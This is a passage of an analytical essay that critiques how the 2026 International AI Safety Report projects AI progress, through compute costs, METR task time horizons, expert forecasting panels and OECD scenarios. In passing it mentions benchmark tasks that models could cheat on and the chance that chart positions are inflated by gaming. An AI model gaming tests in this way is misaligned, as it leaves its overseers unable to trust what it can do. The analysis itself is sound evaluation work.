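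This is a better question, but the 2026 report does not apply it to its own projections. The 125-fold projection in its key information leaves out cost, which we can estimate from the cost figures. If Grok 4 cost $500 million and chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year for five years, a run 125 times as large would cost about $8.5 billion, within the range that the report gives for the next generation of models. A run 3,000 times as large, as growth of 5x a year implies, would cost about $200 billion.

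Buying the hardware would cost far more, since purchase prices in the study were 10 to 100 times the amortised cost. Even at the lower ratio, the larger run would need about $2 trillion of hardware. Companies could spread that cost over other uses of the hardware, and chips could improve faster than they have recently. But unless AI revenue grows enormously, a lack of money is likely to end growth of 5x a year before 2030, even if the power and chips are available.

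## Summarising task time horizons

The October 2025 Key Update and the 2026 report both use METR's time horizons as evidence of what AI models can do. The 2026 report projects these horizons to 2030, assuming they keep doubling every seven months. METR's data already pointed to a faster recent trend when the report came out.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from tasks that take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, to tasks that take about 30 hours.

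For most of the tasks, METR timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR counts only the successful attempts and combines their times with a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which there were no human times.

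AI agents, which are AI models combined with software that lets them run programs and use other tools, then attempted the same tasks. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and METR recorded every attempt as a success or a failure.

From these results METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of human time. It uses a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones:

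p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. p is 80% when t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. A curve with h = 120 minutes and β = 1 fits these rates exactly, because 1 / (1 + 30/120) = 0.8 and 1 / (1 + 480/120) = 0.2. The agent's 50% time horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. If the best agent released 14 months later has a 50% time horizon of eight hours, the horizon has doubled twice, or once every seven months.

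With more than two models, METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line, as analysts do for training compute. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, which is used as a measure of difficulty, not to how long the agent works. Agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success can also be well above or below 50% on individual two-hour tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

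### What the editions reported

The 2025 report appeared two months before this study. The closest evidence in the report was METR's comparison of AI agents with human engineers on research tasks. Those tasks all take eight hours, so they could not show how success changes with task length, although Kwa and colleagues later included them in their larger set. Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of rating AI by human working time to a 2023 essay by Richard Ngo, but nobody had yet collected the data for a trend.

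In the October 2025 Key Update, Bengio reported that the best 50% horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. He added that preliminary analysis suggested similar exponential trends in other fields. The 2026 report emphasised the 80% horizon more, and its figures vary slightly between passages.

| Passage | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First Key Update | Over 2 hours, from 18 minutes a year earlier | Not given |
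| 2026 report, key developments | Not given | About half an hour, from under 10 minutes a year earlier |
| 2026 report, current capabilities | Just over 2 hours | 25 minutes |
| 2026 report, capabilities by 2030 | Not given | 30 minutes |
| 2026 report, technical supplement | 2.5 hours | 20 to 30 minutes |

These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. But the supplement also states that models with 50% success at 2.5 hours "fall below 25%" at four hours, which does not fit the other numbers. A logistic curve that passes through 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 2.5 hours gives about 40% at four hours, and reaches 25% only at about ten hours. The supplement's figure therefore makes the decline look much sharper than METR's model implies. It may come from particular tasks, whose results scatter around the curve.

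Bengio and colleagues give a doubling time of seven months for task time horizons. They write that if this trend continues, AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Elsewhere in the same section, they give 2027–2028 for tasks lasting several hours.

This projection is more cautious than the study's. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the 50% horizon and expected it to reach one month of work, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. Bengio and colleagues chose the 80% horizon, which is closer to the reliability an employer would want.

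### The caveats that Bengio and colleagues kept

Bengio and colleagues repeat several of the study's warnings. They write that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professional settings, and that reaching a high enough rate may require innovations. They also warn that the tasks lack difficulties of real work, such as limited resources, missing information and the need to coordinate with other agents. The key information keeps the restriction to "well-scoped" tasks but omits the success rate.

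The International AI Safety Report doesn't mention how uncertain the individual measurements are. METR's original estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes. The report also doesn't explain whose working time the horizon refers to. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A "two-hour task" is therefore closer to two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer than for an experienced employee.

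The most important omission is that progress may have sped up. Kwa and colleagues mention this in their abstract, and found a doubling time of 143 days (under five months) using only models from 2024. They had little confidence in the recent trend because it came from few models. But the Key Update's figures also suggest faster progress, since a rise from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year means doubling at least every 4.4 months. The 2026 report should at least have shown what the faster rate would imply for 2030.

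### A new set of tasks and a corrected curve

On 29 January 2026, five days before the 2026 report appeared, METR (2026) released a revised measurement, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because they were confusing, had faulty scoring or were easy to cheat on. It moved the tests to Inspect, software developed by the UK AI Security Institute, but this made little difference to the results.

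| | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version), 50% horizon | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5, 50% horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
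| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time stayed the same partly because METR reused its old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The recent trend became steeper because estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so some of the apparent speed-up between the two versions comes from the choice of tasks. But even with the original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was much shorter than seven months.

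The International AI Safety Report could hardly have used a revision that came out in the same week. But its figure of "just over two hours" was out of date even by METR's earlier measurements. METR had published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025.

METR then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that the calculation had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This made the 50% horizons of strong models too long, and the correction reduced them by up to 20%. The mistake also made 80% horizons generally too short, so the 25 minutes in the 2026 report was, if anything, an underestimate.

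The third change was a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's current tasks. METR issued it on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, had already called even the expanded task set "nearly saturated".

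### Testing the seven-month projection

If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow from 25 minutes when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to three hours about 20 months later, in April 2027. The next table extends that calculation and compares it with one that uses a four-month doubling time.

| Date | 80% horizon, doubling every seven months | 80% horizon, doubling every four months |
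|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| February 2026 | 45 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Start of 2027 | 2 hours 15 minutes | 8 hours |
| Start of 2028 | 7 hours | 63 hours |
| Start of 2030 | 79 hours | 4,060 hours |

The projection in the 2026 report fits the middle column. Seventy-nine hours is about ten working days, which the report reasonably describes as several days. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon at the start of 2030 would instead be about two years of full-time work, and few policymakers would prepare for both outcomes in the same way.

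Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, close to the four-month column. This comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks and corrected its curve since the 25-minute estimate. METR measured both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the new tasks, so their 50% horizons are easier to compare. These rose from 214 minutes to 12 hours in six months, whereas doubling every seven months would have given about six and a half hours.

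Two models are a weak basis for a growth rate. Counting only the tasks METR has kept private lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes and lengthens the doubling time since GPT-5 from three and a half months to roughly six. But the next model on the chart also supports faster growth. In May 2026, nine months after GPT-5, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and even 16 hours would mean a doubling about every four months since GPT-5.

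The estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon depends on the ratio assumed between its 50% and 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which would give Mythos Preview roughly three to four hours, about a year ahead of the seven-month schedule. The gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to tenfold, which would give Mythos Preview only about an hour and a half. Both estimates exceed the schedule's one hour.

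A doubling time of seven months therefore describes the average since 2019 well but is too slow for the period since 2024. The 2026 report was right to add the condition that the trend continues, but it used the slower of two available trends without mentioning the other. Growth could still slow again. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, puts the current pace at about tenfold a year but expects it to fall in 2026 or 2027. It argues that recent gains came from rapidly increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which models learn from successful attempts at problems, and that this compute can't keep growing so fast once it makes up a large share of the total.

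### The shortage of long tasks

Critics have focused on how few tasks support the most recent data points. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were advancing. Solving one or two more of them would have raised a model's horizon noticeably. Many were cybersecurity exercises or machine learning tasks, which AI companies train their models to do for commercial reasons. A company could therefore improve its position on the chart, even unintentionally, without making its model better at other long tasks.

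Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7 when METR leaves out public tasks, and most of that drop comes from the five research engineering tasks that remain in the set. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of problem. METR may well be right, but the horizon still depends heavily on whether a handful of such tasks are included.

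METR's researchers accept that the set is small. In a discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the study's authors said the team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. In a note on limitations published by METR (2026), one of the study's main authors defended the set as adequate for its purpose of estimating the long-run trend, but he had "increasing worries" as models approached the limit of the tasks.

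His defence works for the trend since 2019, in which horizons grew from seconds to hours. Errors in the estimates for individual models also tend to go in the same direction, because a set of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon. His defence works less well for deciding whether growth has sped up since 2024, because that depends on the longest tasks and the fewest models.

### How long people really take

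The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that an expert's value replaces measured human times for 29% of the tasks in the current set. METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

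Some of these errors raise the estimated horizons and others lower them. The longest recorded task times are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction would reduce their 50% horizons by about 30%, but anything from no reduction to 60% is plausible. On the other hand, METR ignores failed human attempts, although someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failures would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

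Systematic errors in human times affect the trend much less than the horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At seven months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error would move a projected date by about eight months.

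The exception is an error that grows with the length of the task. Tom Cunningham of METR points out that if researchers systematically misjudge the long tasks, METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but could not test this without more data from METR. The possibility of such an error is the best reason for caution about the four-month doubling time. METR could resolve much of the uncertainty by timing people on more of the long tasks, though that is slow and expensive.

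### Success rates and the shape of the curve

The trend in time horizons depends little on the seemingly arbitrary choice of a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time at 80% (204 days) as at 50% (207 days). The horizons themselves are much shorter at 80%, and a tool that fails half the time is of little use for many jobs.

However, the two horizons are not independent checks, because METR derives both from the same curve, which has only two fitted parameters per model. Better results on very long tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model does just as well on short ones. METR's note on limitations calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". Bengio and colleagues' preference for it is understandable, but they based their projection on the statistically weaker measure.

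METR can't give a time horizon at the reliability many professional uses would need. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, with hardly any faulty ones. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99%.

A fixed success rate can also be too demanding for long tasks, because people often fail at them too. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks outside the very short set. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's trend probably understates progress towards human-level performance, because METR applies the same success rate at every task length. The analysis instead measures AI against human success rates and concludes that growth is faster than exponential. Its author concedes that the current human data are not good enough for an accurate prediction,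 and METR's account of why people failed supports this.

Time horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems sometimes fail these, and a few such failures can distort the whole fit. METR recalculated the results for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this assumed better performance, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR says these changes generally stay within its published confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty.

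Nguyen and Fithian question the more basic assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

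The 2026 report opens with the rise in time horizons from under 10 minutes to about half an hour at 80% success. This whole increase lies in the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found, so it probably represents a smaller improvement than the threefold growth suggests. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if they are right, equal steps on the chart do not always represent equal progress, which makes a constant doubling time harder to interpret.

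### Software tasks and messier work

METR's tasks come mostly from software, and horizons in other fields can be very different. METR found similar horizons in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for using a computer through its visual display. At seven months per doubling, that gap equals three or four years of progress. METR says the other fields it has studied show similar exponential trends, though at different levels. Bengio and colleagues limit their projection to software and fairly describe projections for other domains as scarce.

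Software work outside a test also differs from METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend applies to harder conditions, though only for tasks that a computer can score. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on automatically scored tasks, so models may improve faster on METR's tests than at work that needs a human judge. METR has found that agents score substantially lower when it assesses their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

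In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy and technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from AI companies to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in actual research at OpenAI and Google than METR's chart suggests. By his account, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. The growth comparison covers only four months, and the data are companies' own figures for their own work. But unlike the messiness ratings, they cast doubt on the growth rate as well as the level.

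METR has since made its tests longer and more open-ended. On 20 November 2026 it published an update whose title describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

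Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group for the 2026 report, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results do not contradict the report's projection, which covers only well-scoped software tasks, but they make it riskier to treat "several days" of software work as equivalent to several days of a researcher's or manager's work, much of which is deciding what to do next.

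## Using expert surveys and scenarios

In the 2024 interim report, Bengio wrote that there was no consensus on how to predict AI progress, so a wide range of scenarios seemed possible. Some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. A minister reading this would learn that experts disagreed, but not how many held each view or what either future would look like in a given year.

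The 2026 International AI Safety Report aims to be more specific by using numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, as its foreword explains.

### How the institute collects forecasts

Most of the institute's figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that began in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's 339 experts answer a new set of questions every month. They include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the technology industry. The institute also surveys superforecasters and the general public.

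Participation varies between survey waves, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 97 policy think tank staff, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 industry professionals. Fewer than a quarter of them were computer scientists, though readers of the 2026 report may take "experts" to mean AI researchers.

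Some questions ask for a probability, such as the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Others ask for a quantity in a given year. For these, each panellist gives a median, the value they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below, and the institute reports the median of those answers. This stops a few extreme answers from dominating the result, but it doesn't show how much the panellists disagreed.

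In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one panellist explains his answers to a question about driverless ride-hailing. He assumed that the figure would roughly double every year, from 2.2% in 2027 to 17.3% in 2030. The expert median for 2027 was 7.3%, more than three times his. He also warned that an accident and a regulatory backlash could halt growth for a year and change his forecast dramatically. He extrapolated a trend and allowed for setbacks, so a survey still has the weaknesses of trend lines, but it also collects many people's views on whether the trend will continue, along with their written reasons.

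Bengio and colleagues use the same research to support their statement that autonomous vehicle deployment will still be limited in 2030. They list the barriers that experts mentioned but give no percentage, although a percentage would have been much easier to check.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists three common problems with expert surveys: answers can depend on how a question is worded (framing effects), who agrees to take part (selection bias), and any number the respondent has just seen (anchoring). LEAP's main improvement is that it surveys the same people repeatedly. If a survey recruits new respondents each year, the median can move just because different people answered, whereas with a fixed panel researchers can see who changed their mind. But a fixed panel doesn't correct bias in how its members were recruited.

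### The FrontierMath forecast

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded, has four tiers of difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that experts saw a 50% chance of AI models reaching 55% accuracy by 2027 and 75% accuracy by 2030 on "undergraduate-level" problems. That description fits only part of the benchmark, which also has graduate-level problems. Epoch AI usually groups Tiers 1 to 3 together and scores Tier 4, the hardest, separately.

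The forecast looked moderately ambitious when the panel made it. According to the OECD, the best models had gone from solving 2% of FrontierMath problems in 2024 to 20% in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published soon after its report on AI in 2030, found that models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. To reach the experts' figure for 2027, one model would therefore have to match what existing models could already solve collectively.

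The 2030 forecast has almost certainly come true about four years early. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on Tier 4 in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. This is only indirect evidence, because the forecast was about the easier problems in Tiers 1 to 3. However, Epoch AI found that models solve more problems in the lower tiers, so a model that scores about 98% on Tier 4 is very unlikely to score below 75% on Tiers 1 to 3.

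However, the test had changed in the meantime. When Epoch AI made its count, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be safe. In June 2026 it released a corrected version. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In the worst case, if all those errors had made the scoring program reject a correct answer, no model could have scored above 58% on the old version, so none could have reached the forecast 75%. The real effect was probably smaller, since some errors would not have changed the score. Still, the experts unknowingly forecast results on a faulty test, and part of their apparent pessimism may come from comparing their forecasts with results on the corrected version.

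The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a report on the fourth survey of its own expert panel, concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A larger panel would not solve this, because averaging over hundreds of people cancels errors that point in different directions but not an error that most of them share.

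A panel with different members might have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, including on FrontierMath, than people who expected it later. The two expectations do not have to go together, because someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still doubt that they are good evidence of general ability. But when they do, the choice of panel members affects the median forecast.

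Policymakers should therefore treat the panel's benchmark forecasts as low estimates. The same correction may not apply to its forecasts of AI adoption, because adoption depends on regulators, infrastructure and public trust as well as on the technology.

### Six years of progress in two

The 2026 report uses a separate and much smaller pilot study to address whether AI could speed up its own development. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes the pilot, which METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The 18 participants were eight experts and ten superforecasters.

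METR chose the experts for their experience in technical AI research or AI forecasting. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine learning research. METR warns that the group does not represent AI experts in general. The superforecasters had either ranked in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency or achieved high accuracy on the public platform Good Judgment Open.

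The main question was about growth in effective compute, here meaning growth in physical compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

The 2025 report's growth rates give a rough idea of what this would take. If compute grows 4x a year and efficiency grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year, or about 3 million-fold in six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow roughly 1,700x a year. Even if physical compute grew 5x a year, better methods would have to contribute about 350x a year, compared with the 2x to 6x in the 2026 report. Both groups in the pilot thought that a significant acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and that techniques applied after pre-training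 were the most likely to speed up.

Bengio and colleagues correctly report that the experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. They add that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, but that figure is for the superforecasters alone.

| Median probability of the acceleration | Eight experts | Ten superforecasters |
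|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The pilot found that the milestone would bring the superforecasters close to the view the experts already held, while the experts' own estimate would barely change. A reader who takes "forecasters" to mean both groups would wrongly conclude either that everyone became more worried or, comparing 18% with the experts' 20%, that the experts became less worried.

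A superforecaster who gives the acceleration an 8% chance overall, and an 18% chance if the milestone is reached, can't consistently put the chance of the milestone above 44%, because 0.44 × 18% is already about 8%. The two figures are medians, which can come from different people, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that many superforecasters doubted that AI would outperform researchers on month-long projects so soon. Evidence that it had done so should change their minds a good deal.

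The experts and superforecasters agreed less when METR asked about extreme events, such as global energy consumption halving or doubling within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when METR told participants to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took the acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. The 2026 report's account of the pilot leaves out this disagreement, although it matters more to a government than the difference between 20% and 8%.

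Bengio and colleagues call the study a pilot but do not give its size. It had eight participants, so the median is the average of the two middle answers, and one different answer could move it noticeably. METR calls the results only "suggestive" and some of the summary figures fragile, because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The increase from 8% to 18% is a reason to watch for month-long research projects by AI, but the study is weak evidence for either percentage.

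### The four OECD scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents OECD scenarios based on a literature review, interviews with nine technical experts, standard foresight methods and extrapolated trends. An OECD group of experts on AI futures then reviewed the scenarios. The working paper does not represent the OECD's official views.

The scenarios for 2030 differ most visibly in how much people still have to do. If progress stalls, users must supply detailed instructions and context and check the results, much as in 2025. If it slows, AI systems are useful assistants that can complete clearly defined work lasting hours or days. If it continues, people set general goals and AI systems carry out digital projects that would take a person a month, learning on the job to some extent. If it accelerates, AI systems match or surpass people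 at most or all cognitive work and can revise their own strategic goals, though robots are usually still less capable than human workers.

Hobbs and colleagues add two sets of numbers to these descriptions. The first set rates AI systems from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity, memory and physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level. The most capable systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The second set projects METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks forward from GPT-5's level in 2025.

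| Scenario | Scores in 2030 | Assumption about time horizons | Software task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 2 to 3 | Level off at twice the 2025 value | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | 2 to 4 | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
| Progress continues | 3 to 4 | Double every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | 4 to 5 | Each doubling is 10% faster | More than a month |

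The OECD team measures task lengths in 24-hour days, so officials who compare these figures with METR's would underestimate what the OECD scenarios describe. GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes, doubled eight times, is about 585 hours. That is 24 of the OECD team's 24-hour days, but three and a half months of full-time work at METR's 167 hours a month. The "2 days" in the slower scenario would take someone six eight-hour days.

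The timing of the fastest scenario depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling is 10% faster, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster, and in 2034 if each were 3% faster.

The OECD team assigns no probabilities to the four scenarios because it considers the uncertainty too great, and it concludes that the evidence cannot rule any of them out. But the experts it interviewed gave something close to a central estimate. The performance they expected by 2030 matched the slower-progress and continued-progress scenarios, though they accepted that a much wider range was plausible. Bengio and colleagues' summary omits this estimate and calls all four scenarios plausible. Readers could easily take that to mean equally likely, which neither the OECD team nor its experts claimed.

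The interviews also make the OECD's work less of an outside check than the foreword suggests. Seven of the nine experts are Bengio and six Senior Advisers to the 2026 report (Stuart Russell, Nick Jennings, Gopal Ramchurn, Fredrik Heintz, Susan Leavy and Álvaro Soto). An eighth, Jonas Sandbrink, works at the UK AI Security Institute, which houses part of the report's secretariat. Only Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, has no such link. Both lead writers of the 2026 report also gave input on the paper. The experts are well qualified and disagree among themselves, and the overlap doesn't make the scenarios wrong. But when the report and the OECD reach similar conclusions, it is partly because they consulted the same people.

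### Where AI stood in 2026

The OECD's analysis, published on 3 February 2026, uses information up to October 2025. Its numbers for stalled progress imply a ceiling of about four and a half hours for software tasks in 2030. Those numbers were out of date before publication, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025.

The other three scenarios can be compared with Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon METR estimated at 16 hours or more in May 2026. The horizon would grow from GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's newer tasks to 16 hours in early 2027 if progress slowed, in November 2026 if it continued and in about October 2026 if it accelerated. The actual result came months ahead of all three. METR warns that measurements at this level are unreliable, and nine months of data are weak evidence about 2030. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that progress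 in software slowed after 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated*, by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry, also examined whether progress had sped up, using four metrics that include METR's time horizons and a mathematics index combining FrontierMath with other tests. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. This doesn't by itself put 2026 in the OECD's fastest scenario, because reasoning models first appeared in 2024, and a trend that sped up then and has since held steady would count as continued progress.

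The OECD's scenarios also cover memory, social skills and robotics, which these metrics do not measure. Interviews by Hobbs and colleagues suggested that progress would be fastest in mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers, and slower in robotics, creativity and open-ended tasks. So far this looks right. AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics and software, while models in METR's later tests still struggled with tasks that need judgement. By late 2026 AI was on or ahead of the path of continued progress in software and mathematics, but there is no comparable evidence for the other abilities.

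None of this rules out a plateau. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stall, which would leave systems in 2030 far more capable than those in their own scenario of stalled progress.

### Numbers or descriptions

The FrontierMath forecast named a test, a score and a year, so everyone could see within about a year that it was wrong. The OECD's four scenarios range from a standstill to AI that surpasses people, so almost any outcome in 2030 will fit one of them. Because the set as a whole can hardly be proved wrong, nobody can learn from its mistakes the way the institute has learned from its own.

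Numbers also make disagreements easier to compare. In the METR pilot, the two groups' estimates for an extreme event differed at least 36-fold, which readers would have missed if both groups had called it "unlikely", as they might have. But a number can look more exact than it is. The experts' move from 20% to 20.5% is not meaningful in a group of eight. People can also easily leave out a percentage's sample size and conditions when they copy it into another document, as happened with the 18%.

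The Forecasting Research Institute has also misstated one of its own survey results. It asked LEAP panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance of that scenario. These are different quantities. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose rapid progress. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

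Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a similar complaint about the fifth survey, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. It argues that the institute's blog post lacked the full report's nuance and left a very different impression. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but readers can check its complaint by comparing the post with the report.

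These are mostly faults of reporting, and they are easy to fix. The International AI Safety Report could print the sample size, the group surveyed and the spread of answers beside each forecast, and note when the forecasters have a record of guessing too low. Uncertainty does little to justify the lack of probabilities in the OECD's work, since a wide range of estimates would have expressed that uncertainty better than giving none. A median from only nine interviewees would have been fragile, but listing their individual estimates would have shown governments which futures these experts thought remote and which they expected.

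## Stating uncertainty and disagreement

The International AI Safety Report gives probabilities for few of its statements about future AI progress, so readers mostly have to judge from the wording how sure the experts are and how much they disagree. The wording changed with every full-length edition, but the range of possible futures it describes never narrowed.

### How the wording changed

| Edition | Range of possible progress | Support for it |
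|---|---|---|
| 2024 interim report | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Different experts support different speeds |
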